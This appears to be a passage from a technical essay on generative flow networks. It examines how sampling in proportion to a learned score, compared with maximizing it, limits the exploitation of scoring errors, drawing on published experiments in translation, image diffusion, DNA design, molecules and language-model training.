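Xu argues that detecting a gap takes less computation than filling it, because one good point that the sampler never reaches is enough to show that something is missing. Xu's method starts many searches from scattered points, climbs to the nearest peaks, estimates how much probability each peak holds, and compares this with where the sampler's draws land. On test problems with known answers, it estimated the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler. A standard alternative was less accurate and used 70% to 280% of the training computation.

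Xu checks whether the search has found everything by comparing its results with those of a search from a quarter as many starting points. Across 60 test runs, 16 estimates passed this check, and 15 of them were accurate to within 0.01. For the other, both searches had found the same four of eight modes, and the estimate was off by 0.29. Xu proves that no finite number of evaluations can certify that nothing is missing, which agrees with the altimeter picture in the Scientist AI proposal.

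The search also relies on slopes and curvature, which causal graphs and written theories do not have. Developers could still apply the principle to them by collecting good hypotheses from other sources, such as a random walk through the graphs or the published literature, and checking what probability the sampler gives each one. Detecting mode collapse is one of the main tasks of *GFlowState* (2026), a visual tool for following GFlowNet training that lets developers supply a reference set for comparison.

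### Can the network guess the modes it has not visited?

In the altimeter picture, the hope is that a network will recognize patterns and infer where the unvisited mountains are. Krichel and colleagues tested this on square grids with nine high-reward regions. They hid about three-quarters of the squares, 48 on an 8-by-8 grid and 675 on a 30-by-30 one, by never training on paths that included them. They compared the network's exact distribution with the correct one and averaged the results over seven runs. Networks trained with a loss that balances one step at a time rebuilt the hidden parts slightly better than networks trained with trajectory balance.

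In another test, the network could not end its path beyond a certain distance from the start. With a limit of seven steps, it placed the hidden high-reward regions correctly, but with a limit of 12 steps on a larger grid, it did worse on the squares farthest from those it had trained on. These grids are small and orderly, and a theory that overturns current science may resemble those farthest squares.

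In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024) used a space of 72,296 small graphs, for which they could compute every probability exactly. They held out a tenth of the graphs, choosing some graphs along with everything that could grow out of them. Networks that learned the correct step probabilities on the other nine-tenths recovered the overall distribution well, sometimes better than GFlowNets trained on the whole space. The test was somewhat lenient, because the correct probabilities for the early steps already reflect the scores of the held-out graphs.

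They also found that a network can score graphs much more accurately than it samples them. A GFlowNet's flows imply a score for every object. When they trained networks on a fixed selection of graphs instead of the networks' own output, some networks sampled from badly wrong distributions. The scores implied by those networks' flows were still reasonably accurate, even for graphs that were not in their training data.

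## What does biased training data do to the protection?

A generative flow network can learn from construction paths that it did not generate, such as random paths, paths stored from earlier in training, or paths to molecules that a laboratory has already measured. In theory, the source of the paths does not affect what the network finally samples, but in practice it determines where the network is accurate. The limits on how much a sampler can exploit scoring errors assume that it samples in proportion to the score, so they fail for hypotheses that training reaches too rarely.

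### What the guarantee requires

Off-policy training uses paths chosen by something other than the sampler's current behaviour. Bengio and colleagues proved in their 2021 paper on molecules that it still leads to proportional sampling if every path the correct sampler could take has some chance of appearing in training, the network can represent the correct flows exactly, and training reaches the lowest possible average loss.

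The loss on a path is zero if the two sides of the balance equation agree, and positive otherwise. A weighted average of these losses is therefore zero only if every path with positive weight has zero loss. Changing how often training visits each path changes the weights, but the same network still brings the average to zero.

The first condition matters a great deal. Suppose a developer trains on a fixed set of paths that lead only to the ten sound hypotheses in the 1,001-hypothesis example and 500 of the weak ones. The learned scores of these 510 hypotheses add up to 90. If each hypothesis has a single path, a learned total, Z, of 150 can satisfy trajectory balance on every training path, with a probability of 8/150 for each sound hypothesis and 0.02/150 for each of the 500 weak ones. Together, the 510 hypotheses then receive 90/150, or 60%, of the draws.

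The other 40% of the probability goes to the 491 hypotheses that training never scored, and the loss stays at zero however the network divides it among them. The network could put all 40% on the flawed hypothesis, which a correct sampler would draw 9.1% of the time. The loss would also be zero if the learned total, Z, were 90, which would leave no probability for the unscored hypotheses. Fixing Z at its correct value of 109.8 would reduce their share to the correct 18%, but the network could still divide that 18% incorrectly among them.

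A network that also trained on its own samples would soon draw one of the 491 and be corrected. But even if training visits everything, a real network has limited capacity and never reaches zero loss, so biased training data can have the same effect as an error in the score. Suppose the network cannot tell apart two hypotheses, one with a score of 50 and the other with a score of 1, and so must give them the same probability. If 99% of the training paths for this pair lead to the first, the average loss is smallest when the network treats both as if they scored about 48. It then underrates the first by 4% and overrates the second 48-fold. With equal numbers of paths, each would be off by a factor of about 7.

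Hu and colleagues give a bound that shows how much coverage matters:

forward KL + reverse KL ≤ c · √(2 · r · loss)

Here the loss is half the average squared logarithm of the mismatch on the training paths, and c is at most 2 for trajectory balance. The coverage ratio r is the largest value, over all paths, of a path's share of the total disagreement between the sampler and its target divided by its share of the training paths. With a loss of 0.01, or a typical mismatch of about 14%, the bound is 0.28 if r is 1 and 8.9 if r is 1,000. If training never visits a path where the sampler is wrong, r is infinite and the bound is useless.

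Yu reaches a similar conclusion for a different form of the loss. The number of training paths needed grows with the largest ratio of a path's probability under the correct sampler to its probability in training. If an important path is a thousand times less likely in training than under the correct sampler, the network may need about a thousand times as many training paths.

Even coverage can still lead to inaccurate sampling, however. In another experiment on their small graphs, Atanackovic and Bengio mixed the network's own steps with those of a policy that reaches every graph equally often. On the two harder tasks, the network sampled most accurately when it trained on its own paths, and poorly when it trained only on paths from the even policy. On grids and sequences, which were easier, training on paths from other sources worked adequately.

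### Random steps and larger batches

Variety usually comes from a few random steps. In the 2021 molecule experiments, the sampler chose uniformly at random 5% of the time. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compares this with other sources of variety on a grid designed to mislead the sampler. The sampler starts in one corner and can only move away from it. The best squares score about 2, but they are surrounded by a band of squares scoring 0.00001, and a decoy region in the middle scores 0.1. The table gives the average number of top-scoring squares found over five runs and the distance between the sampled and correct distributions, in units of 10⁻⁵.

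| Source of training paths | 128 × 128 grid: found, of 676 | Sampling error | 256 × 256 grid: found | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own samples | 645 | 2.20 | 734 | 1.74 |
| With random steps | 555 | 3.59 | 673 | 1.75 |
| With replay of high scores | 676 | 4.54 | 2,165 | 1.55 |
| With replay of high losses | 669 | 4.88 | 2,055 | 1.71 |
| With an adaptive teacher | 676 | 2.13 | 2,453 | 0.94 |

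Random steps increased the error on the smaller grid and hardly changed it on the larger one. Drawing more paths from the same network doesn't help much either. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that if a network reaches some region with probability ε, finding it takes about 1/ε paths, however many computers share the work.

One method trains several networks at once and pushes them to sample different hypotheses. A classifier learns to predict which network produced each hypothesis, and each network trains on the hypothesis with its score multiplied by the classifier's probability for that network. If a hypothesis scores 8 and the classifier splits it 75:25 between two networks, they train on scores of 6 and 2. These scores always add up to the original, so choosing a network in proportion to its learned total score and then sampling from it draws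 hypotheses in proportion to their original scores.

On a genome-design task, 64 networks trained this way, which also passed paths to one another, found 39% of the 1,024 best solutions. The same number of independent networks found 31%, and 64 copies of one network training in parallel found 20%. All three setups used the same total number of paths. On a grid with a few tiny, distant modes, adding networks did not help, because it was hard to reach any mode at all. The method also depends on the learned totals being accurate. If two networks should both have a total of 90 but one has settled at 150, that network will get 62.5% of the draws instead of half.

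### Replay and local search

With replay, the program stores objects from earlier in training and trains on them again. On the larger grid, replaying the highest-scoring objects found nearly three times as many top squares as training on the network's own samples. On the smaller grid, it found all the top squares, but the sampling error doubled.

Replay can only return to objects the sampler has already visited. When the score contains errors, a replay store ranked by score also fills up with overrated objects. This would do no harm at zero loss, since replay does not change the target. But a network with limited capacity will learn the inflated scores most accurately and make its mistakes elsewhere.

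Local search looks for new objects near known ones. It undoes the last few steps of a construction, rebuilds the object differently, and keeps or rejects the result. One rule always keeps an improvement and rejects anything worse, while another sometimes accepts a lower score, as Markov chain Monte Carlo does. Kim, Choi and colleagues found that local search sped up the discovery of modes on a four-dimensional grid. If the score is faulty, the first rule moves the search towards nearby objects that the score overrates. When a program writes a sequence from left to right, local search also rarely tries a different beginning, because undoing the last steps changes only the end.

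### Adaptive teachers

Kim, Choi and colleagues' own method trains a second network, the teacher, to produce objects on which the main sampler, the student, has a high loss. Unlike a replay store, the teacher can generate objects that neither network has seen. It draws an object in proportion to roughly

student's loss × 20 if the student underrates the object × scoreᵅ

where α sets how strongly the teacher prefers high scores. The factor of 20 directs it to the modes that the student is missing, and not to those it samples too often.

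The teacher gave the best results on both grids in the table. On the four-dimensional grid, with 32 positions per dimension, it found 247 of the 1,296 top-scoring points, compared with 17 for the student alone. It still missed four-fifths of them, and the measured sampling error stayed about the same. On a continuous problem with 25 separate peaks, a measure of missing coverage, which is zero for a perfect sampler, fell from 18.3 to 0.1.

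Dall'Antonia and colleagues argue that a teacher of this kind may still spend too much effort on states the student has already learned well. Their explorer goes only to objects for which the score implied by the student's flows is below a set fraction of the real score. In their tests on a small grid, the student reached the correct distribution faster with this explorer than with the teacher.

None of these methods distinguishes a neglected good hypothesis from a neglected overrated one. Suppose the student in the 1,001-hypothesis example samples only two of the sound hypotheses and gives the flawed one and each of the other eight a probability of one in a billion. Each of these nine has a loss of about 400. With α = 1, the teacher would visit the flawed hypothesis about 28% more often than each of the missing sound ones, because its learned score is higher. If the teacher succeeded, the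 student would sample hypotheses in the proportions the learned score requires, including the flawed one 9.1% of the time. Better coverage therefore reduces the share of samples that go to errors the sampler has already found, but it also leads the sampler to new ones.

### Scores queried far from their own data

Exploration methods generally assume that the score is right wherever the search goes, but a learned score is usually right only near its training data. In *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this on DNA sequences eight letters long, where laboratory measurements exist for every possible sequence. They trained a predictor on 1,024 low-scoring sequences close to a single starting point. It was accurate on those sequences, but its predictions matched the measurements less and less farther away from them.

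Two common practices make this worse. A network that builds sequences from scratch often generates ones far from the training data. Many systems, including this one, also add a bonus for the predictor's uncertainty to encourage exploration, which raises scores most where the predictor is least certain.

The remedy, conservative search, starts from a high-scoring sequence that has already been measured. It blanks out each letter with probability δ, and the generative flow network fills in the gaps. The network trains on the results, and the same procedure chooses which sequences to measure next. δ starts at 0.5 for short sequences and 0.05 for proteins, and it shrinks when the predictor is less certain about the starting sequence.

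In a protein of 238 amino acids, this blanks out about 12 positions on average. Fewer than one draw in ten million would change more than 35, whatever the score. This works somewhat like a quantilizer's base distribution, because the search can't move towards a protein far from every measured one, even if the score overrates it. Among proteins close to the measured ones, scoring errors aren't limited in this way, and the network may fill the blanked positions with amino acids that the predictor overrates.

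On two protein tasks, with ten rounds of 128 measurements each, most competing methods never beat the best sequence in the starting data. Conservative search beat it after one round. For one of the tasks, a fluorescent protein, another trained model replaced the laboratory measurements. On that task and on RNA, conservative search found higher-scoring sequences than the unrestricted network did, but with slightly less variety. Its advantage shrank as δ approached 1, where nothing of the starting sequence remains. The advantage persisted when removing the better sequences from the training data weakened the predictor.

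The paper acknowledges that this does not repair the predictor. The adjustment of δ also has a limitation: it uses the uncertainty at the measured sequence, but the mistakes that matter are at the edited sequence, where the predictor may be wrong even if it is confident about the measured one.

*Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (2022) introduced a milder measure, filling part of every training batch with paths to measured sequences. The paper's reasons are that the network becomes accurate near the good examples and that training is certain to explore around them. The guarantee still holds only if the mixture can produce every possible path. The measure protects the sampler near the data but does not stop it from querying the predictor elsewhere.

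### Training without a learned score

If the learned score is unreliable, one option is to train the sampler only on measured objects, without the score. *Beyond the Proxy* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this proxy-free training. Earlier versions kept the sampler close to the paths in the dataset, which limited what it could discover.

Their method first learns a value for each construction step. It gives more weight to paths that end in high-scoring objects, trains a classifier to tell the steps in those paths from an imitator's steps, and uses the classifier's output as the value. It then removes steps with unusually low values and trains the flow network on the rest, using only the measured scores. Errors in the step values can therefore remove good routes, but they never enter the training loss directly.

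The paper proves that if the network samples correctly from the objects left after pruning, the distance from the original target equals the share of the total score that the removed objects held. The remaining objects keep their relative proportions. In the 1,001-hypothesis example, removing only the flawed hypothesis would shift 9.1% of the draws to the others, which would be an improvement. Removing one sound hypothesis would shift 7.3%, and if it was the only one predicting an accident, the estimated risk would fall to zero.

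Pruning also helps with the 40% problem by leaving fewer unmeasured objects that sampling can reach, though some of the remaining steps may still lead to such objects.

### Symmetric construction steps

Some errors remain even with perfect coverage because the training equations count the steps incorrectly. One such error is ignoring the number of orders in which an object can be built. Backward probabilities correct this. Symmetry causes another error. For example, once the program has built a ring of six identical atoms, it can stop there or attach a group to any one of the atoms and then stop. All six attachments give the same molecule.

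Suppose the plain ring and the ring with the group both have a score of 1, so each should be drawn half the time. If the training equation uses only the probability of the particular position chosen, the loss is zero when each of the six positions and the "stop" option has a probability of 1/7. The sampler then produces the ring with the group six times out of seven, and the learned total is 7 instead of 2. More training data would not correct this. The remedy is to add up the probabilities of equivalent steps before computing the loss, which Atanackovic and Bengio call essential for learning the right distribution over graphs.

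Causal graphs over named variables mostly avoid the problem, since an arrow from smoking to cancer is not interchangeable with any other. The problem returns when hypotheses include unnamed hidden causes. If a theory has six identical hidden variables, adding an arrow from any of them gives the same new theory, and a sampler that doesn't correct for this would favour that theory by a factor of six.

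### The experiment generator in the Scientist AI proposal

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal also uses a generative flow network to choose experiments. The network would sample experiments with higher information gain more often. Information gain is how much an experiment's result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. Computing it exactly would require simulating many theories and outcomes for every experiment, so a second network learns to estimate it.

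The training examples for this estimator come from three draws. An exploratory version of the current generator proposes an experiment, the Scientist AI samples a relevant theory from its posterior, and it then samples an outcome, assuming that the theory is correct. The estimator's target is

log [ P(outcome given theory and experiment) / P(outcome given experiment) ]

and the average of this over many draws is the information gain. If two equally likely theories predict opposite results, the ratio is 1/0.5 and the gain is one bit. If they predict the same result, the ratio is 1 and the gain is zero.

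The generator therefore helps to choose the data that train its own score. This loop corrects overestimates better than underestimates. If the estimator overrates an experiment, the generator proposes it often, the system computes more targets for it, and the estimate comes down. The generator seldom proposes an experiment that the estimator underrates, so that error can persist. If 5% of proposals are chosen uniformly at random from a million possible experiments, an experiment that the generator itself never proposes would come up on average once in 20 million proposals.

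The proposal cites the work on adaptive teachers as a way to choose these examples. A teacher would help the generator match the estimated gains, but it measures the generator's loss against those same estimates, so an underrated experiment that the generator rarely proposes would show no loss. Finding such an experiment would require searching for errors in the estimator, for instance by computing fresh targets for experiments where several estimators disagree.

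The proposal has an advantage over protein design here, because each new target requires computing time instead of a laboratory measurement. But the targets come from the system's own posterior, so they have the same gaps. In the earlier example, three of the ten sound hypotheses predicted harm and held 21.9% of the weight. An experiment that settled whether they were right would have an information gain of about 0.76 bits. A collapsed sampler that had lost all three would compute a gain of zero, so the generator would not favor the experiment that could reveal the omission.

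Choosing experiments in this way does not by itself bias the posterior. The probability of choosing an experiment depends on the earlier data, which are the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels in the ratio of any two posterior probabilities. This argument holds for exact likelihoods, but a network that estimates likelihoods learns mostly from the experiments the generator selected and may be least accurate on those it did not select.

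## What do experiments show when sampling and maximizing use the same imperfect score?

In most of these experiments, sampling gave better results than maximizing when the score had a serious flaw. There were exceptions, and some of the reported gains came from producing more varied outputs rather than from exploiting fewer errors in the score. A useful test runs both methods on the same score and then grades the results by a better measure, as Carey did when he compared quantilizers with a reward maximizer. Counting high-scoring outputs is not enough, because a method can also get them by exploiting errors in the score.

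### When the highest-scoring output is a bad one

A neural translation system builds a translation word by word, gives each word a probability, and scores the whole translation by multiplying these probabilities. Every factor is below 1, so longer translations tend to score lower. For example, a 20-word translation whose words each have probability 0.7 scores about 0.0008. If the system gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, the empty translation scores higher. A sampler would return the empty translation about once in 1,000 draws, but a perfect maximizer would return it every time if no other translation scored above 0.001.

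Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed that this happens in practice. They wrote an exact search that always finds the top-scoring translation and used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. They compared it with two cruder methods, greedy search, which takes the most probable word at each step, and beam search, which keeps the ten best partial translations. The better measure of quality was BLEU, which grades overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

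| Search method | BLEU | Missed the top-scoring translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search did well only because it usually failed to find the top-scoring translation. A larger and better model still gave its highest score to the empty translation for 25.8% of the sentences.

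Stahlberg and Byrne found that adjusting the score for length closed most of the gap in BLEU between exact search and beam search. On about half of the test sentences, exact search had a BLEU of 27.2 with the original score and 36.4 with the adjusted score, while beam search with the original score had 37.0.

*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) compared sampling with beam search on systems that translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. The sampled translations resembled human ones fairly closely in length, vocabulary and word order. Beam search translations resembled human ones less and were usually too short. Empty translations were rare among the samples, so sampling avoided the main error in the score, which is too high for empty translations.

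A single draw is still a poor way to translate a sentence, and Eikema and Aziz did not expect it to beat beam search. On average, the distinct translations among 1,000 draws covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. Because the probability is spread over so many translations, a single draw may be mediocre.

Eikema and Aziz drew many translations and chose among them with a rule called minimum Bayes risk decoding. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes the rule as picking the translation closest to all the other probable ones. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so it would not be chosen even if it were drawn. Eikema and Aziz found that an approximate version of the rule gave competitive results, especially when the system was uncertain.

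Applied to hypotheses, the same rule would pick the one whose predictions agree best with those of the other samples. It would reject an isolated hypothesis that the score overrates, but also an isolated one that correctly predicts an accident, so a guardrail would still need to average the predictions of all the samples.

Image generators have a similar problem. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step, and it implicitly assigns a probability density to every image. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, used that density as the score and steered partly finished images toward the most probable result. When they began steering while the image was still mostly noise, the result tended to be blank. Beginning later gave cartoon-like drawings, and beginning near the end gave blurry images.

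The training data contained no cartoons. On a collection of face photographs, the model's estimate of an image's likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained. In practice, ordinary sampling never returned images with densities as high as those of the cartoons. The better measure of quality here is only a comparison with the training data, which was enough to show that the images were wrong without a numerical grade.

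### Failures without scoring errors

Some of these failures would occur even if the scores were exact. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. Information theorists call this idea typicality, and Eikema and Aziz also mention it.

The choice between sampling and maximizing matters for hypotheses made of many statements, even when the scores are correct. Suppose a theory says whether each of 1,000 components works, and the evidence gives each one an independent 60% chance of working. The most probable theory says that all of them work. On average it is right about 600 components, while a sampled theory is right about only 520. But the sampled theory predicts a realistic number of failures, about 400, and the most probable theory predicts none. Someone who wants to know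 whether the whole system is safe would do better with the sampled theory.

The translation and image results therefore support sampling, but they overstate how well it protects against scoring errors. Experiments with a separate learned reward come closer to measuring that protection.

### Images optimized for a learned reward

In *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, Kim, Kim and Park (2025) used a score from a neural network that rates how attractive an image looks. They checked the results with ImageReward and HPSv2, two other networks that predict human preferences. These networks also make mistakes, but none of the methods had optimized for their ratings.

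The sampler DAS draws images in proportion to their probability under the original model times e^(r/α), where r is the reward. This is the exponential tilt that results from a KL penalty of strength α. DAS develops several candidate images at once. At each step, it uses each unfinished image to predict the reward of the finished one, then redraws the candidates so that those with higher predicted rewards are more likely to continue.

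Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, 2025) ran DAS and several maximizers on the same image generator, using 40 simple prompts about animals. DDPO maximizes the reward by reinforcement learning, TDPO is a version of DDPO designed to limit over-optimization, and DRaFT adjusts the generator directly using the gradient of the reward. The results are averages over three runs, and diversity is the average perceptual difference between images.

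| Method | Attractiveness score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO (maximizes) | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| TDPO (maximizes) | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| DRaFT (maximizes) | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAS (samples) | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |

DRaFT and DAS reached the same attractiveness score, but the average ImageReward fell far below the original generator's with DRaFT and rose above it with DAS. ImageReward grades images one at a time, so variety alone can't explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence here that sampling exploits fewer errors in the score. The maximizers were also unreliable. The standard deviation of ImageReward between runs was 0.64 for DRaFT and 0.03 for DAS.

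The comparison favours the maximizers in one respect, because Lee and colleagues took the results for DDPO and DRaFT from the last checkpoint before their outputs collapsed. They also recorded how DDPO changed during training:

| Rounds of training | Attractiveness score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 6.08 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 6.44 | 0.85 |
| 300 | 6.70 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 6.84 | 0.28 |
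| 500 | 6.82 | −0.44 |

Light optimization improved both measures slightly. Over the next 300 rounds, the attractiveness score kept rising while ImageReward fell, as Goodhart's law predicts. Stopping early would have avoided most of the decline, but only someone with access to ImageReward would know when to stop.

In theory, a KL penalty should turn a maximizer into a sampler of the same tilted distribution, but in these experiments it helped little. DDPO with a penalty reached an ImageReward of 0.47 at an attractiveness score of 6.93, and DRaFT with a penalty reached 0.23 at 6.78. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the reverse KL divergence, which barely penalizes missing modes. A training objective whose ideal solution is proportional sampling therefore gives the protection of proportional sampling only if training gets close to that solution.

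A sampler can also over-optimize. DAS normally raises the weight on the reward gradually, from zero to its full value over the course of sampling. When Kim and colleagues applied the full weight throughout, ImageReward was low even with 32 candidates. With the gradual schedule, four or eight candidates were enough for high values on both measures. Predictions of the finished image are least accurate early on, so a strong early preference for high predicted rewards probably selects for mistakes in those predictions.

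Another experiment with DAS, the sampling method, resembles scientific discovery more closely. The system could measure the attractiveness of only 1,024 images and had to learn an approximate score from those measurements. SEIKO, the comparison method, aims at a similar tilted distribution but adjusts the generator along the slope of the learned score. The SEIKO version that did better on attractiveness scored 6.88 on it and −0.31 on ImageReward, while the matching version of DAS scored 6.77 and 1.25. Sampling therefore did not improve attractiveness, which the learned score approximated, and its advantage appeared only in qualities that the score left out.

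Lee and colleagues developed their own method, DAV, which lies between sampling and maximizing. Each round draws images from the tilted distribution and trains the generator to imitate them, and the next round starts from the updated generator. If each round were exact, it would multiply the target by roughly another factor of e^(r/α), so ten rounds would be like sampling at ten times the original inverse temperature. After 100 rounds, DAV had an attractiveness score of 8.04 and an ImageReward of 0.95, though diversity had fallen to 0.53.

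DAV therefore scored higher than every maximizer in the table and still did slightly better than the original generator on the unseen measure. Lee and colleagues credit the imitation step, which trains the generator to cover every kind of image found in the search. Inverse temperature alone does not easily explain this result, which suggests that how a method raises the score can matter as much as how far it raises it. Sharpening too much was still harmful, since ImageReward and diversity both fell when they set α too low. Choosing the strength of the penalty is generally difficult. Training a separate model for each strength takes too much compute, so *DeRaDiff* describes a way to imitate different strengths while generating images.

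### A mixed result on DNA

Lee and colleagues also designed DNA sequences 200 letters long to increase the activity of a gene. The score came from a neural network that predicts this activity from laboratory measurements. They graded the results with a second network trained on a separate part of the data. They also checked whether an independently trained classifier predicted that the DNA would be accessible inside a cell, which they treat as a test of biological validity. They measured diversity as the average number of single-letter changes needed to turn one sequence into another.

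| Method | Activity (second network) | Accessibility | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.13 | 0.02 | 111.6 |
| DDPO (maximizes) | 7.51 | 0.13 | 49.1 |
| DRAKES (maximizes) | 6.05 | 0.78 | 90.4 |
| SGDD (samples) | 8.66 | 0.23 | 110.1 |
| DAV | 7.71 | 0.55 | 87.9 |

SGDD, which samples from a posterior, produced sequences with the highest activity and kept nearly all of the original generator's diversity. But its sequences had much lower accessibility than those from DRAKES, which adjusts the generator along the slope of the score. They also resembled the most active natural sequences less, with a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 for the two maximizers, DRAKES and DDPO.

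The high activity is weaker evidence than it looks, because both activity networks started from the same pretrained model and may share errors. On the two measures that do not come from an activity network, sampling did worse than DRAKES. Accessibility varied widely across the six DRAKES runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35, but DRAKES's average lead over SGDD was 0.56. The gain from sampling in this experiment was mostly variety, and the maximizers differed from one another as much as from the sampler.

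### Gains that come mostly from variety

For their 2021 molecule experiments with generative flow networks, Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network on 300,000 molecules to predict a docking score, a simulated estimate of how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Its predictions were typically off by about 0.8 on a scale where most scores fell between 0 and 10.

In its best run, the generative flow network found 2,339 distinct molecules with predicted scores above 8. The training data contained only 233, so the network searched well into a region where the predictor had seen few examples. Its top 1,000 molecules were clearly more varied than those from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with an average similarity of 0.44 compared with 0.62. But the scores came from the predictor itself, so we can't tell from these results whether the sampler exploited fewer of the predictor's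 errors.

A second experiment did check the results with the docking program. It started from 2,000 docked molecules. In each round, the program docked 200 new ones and the predictor learned from them. The generative flow network found better molecules than MARS, but MARS is also a sampler, using Markov chain Monte Carlo. PPO's training diverged every time, so the paper reports no docking results for it.

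The only complete comparison with PPO on a better measure than the learned score used an artificial grid. The system learned its score from 512 points, then chose new points to measure over several rounds. The generative flow network improved on the starting data faster than PPO, and its ten best points were farther apart, with an average distance of 0.83 compared with 0.51. Bengio and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to this diversity.

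*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, using language models. It adapts trajectory balance to train models on mathematics and programming problems, and compares it with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reward maximizers. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In mathematics, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. Accuracy on separate tests, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, is a better measure than the training reward.

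| Test | FlowRL | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six mathematics tests, 32B model | 48.4% | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| AIME 2024, 32B model | 24.0% | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| AMC 2023, 32B model | 73.8% | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| Average of six mathematics tests, 7B model | 35.6% | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| AMC 2023, 7B model | 54.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), 7B model | 37.4% | 35.1% | 32.8% |

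FlowRL did better on average, but it scored lower than both maximizers on one mathematics competition at both model sizes, by about nine points or more with the smaller model. Another language model rated FlowRL's solutions as nearly twice as diverse as PPO's.

The gain is unlikely to come from exploiting fewer errors, because a check of the final answer leaves few errors to exploit. FlowRL's target also gives little protection against them. To keep long answers from destabilizing training, Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities in the trajectory balance loss by the answer's length. If the loss were zero, an answer y with length |y| would satisfy

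log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + |y| · (βr − log Z)

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the original one, r is the reward after rescaling within each group of eight attempts, and β is 15. If half of a group is correct, the rescaled rewards are about +1 and −1. A correct answer of 1,000 words or word pieces would then gain a factor of about e^30,000 over an incorrect one of the same length.

At that strength the model would almost never give an answer that the reward marks as wrong. Among correct answers of equal length, it would keep the original model's proportions. FlowRL therefore preserves a variety of correct solutions, which fits the diversity result. If the checker wrongly accepted a flawed solution, its weight would be multiplied by the same enormous factor.

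Details of the training also mattered more than the choice of objective. FlowRL reweights sampled answers to correct for their coming from a slightly older version of the model. When Zhu and colleagues trained the 7B model without this correction, its average on the mathematics tests fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below both maximizers. *GFlowRL* (2026) removes the extra network that learns Z, which was unstable when trained together with a frontier-scale model, and instead estimates Z from the group of sampled answers.

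### Have researchers tested the safeguard on scientific theories?

None of these experiments involved a system that samples scientific theories. The nearest work is on causal graphs, where the largest problem described earlier had 61 genes. Those studies mostly compare samplers with one another or measure how closely a sampler matches its score. For example, *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* includes a causal-graph task but evaluates its methods by how well they explore. Good coverage helps protect against errors, but it does not show how often a sampler returns a hypothesis whose score is too high.

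Causal graphs with five variables would allow a direct test, because a researcher can compute every score exactly. The researcher could choose one graph in every 1,000 at random, multiply its score by 50, and train a sampler and a maximizer on the resulting scores. On average, the altered graphs would hold about 0.1% of the true probability. By the formula for errors of limited size, a perfect sampler would return one of them in less than 5% of draws on average. If the trained sampler returned them more often than a perfect one would, the difference would measure how much protection it loses through imperfect training.
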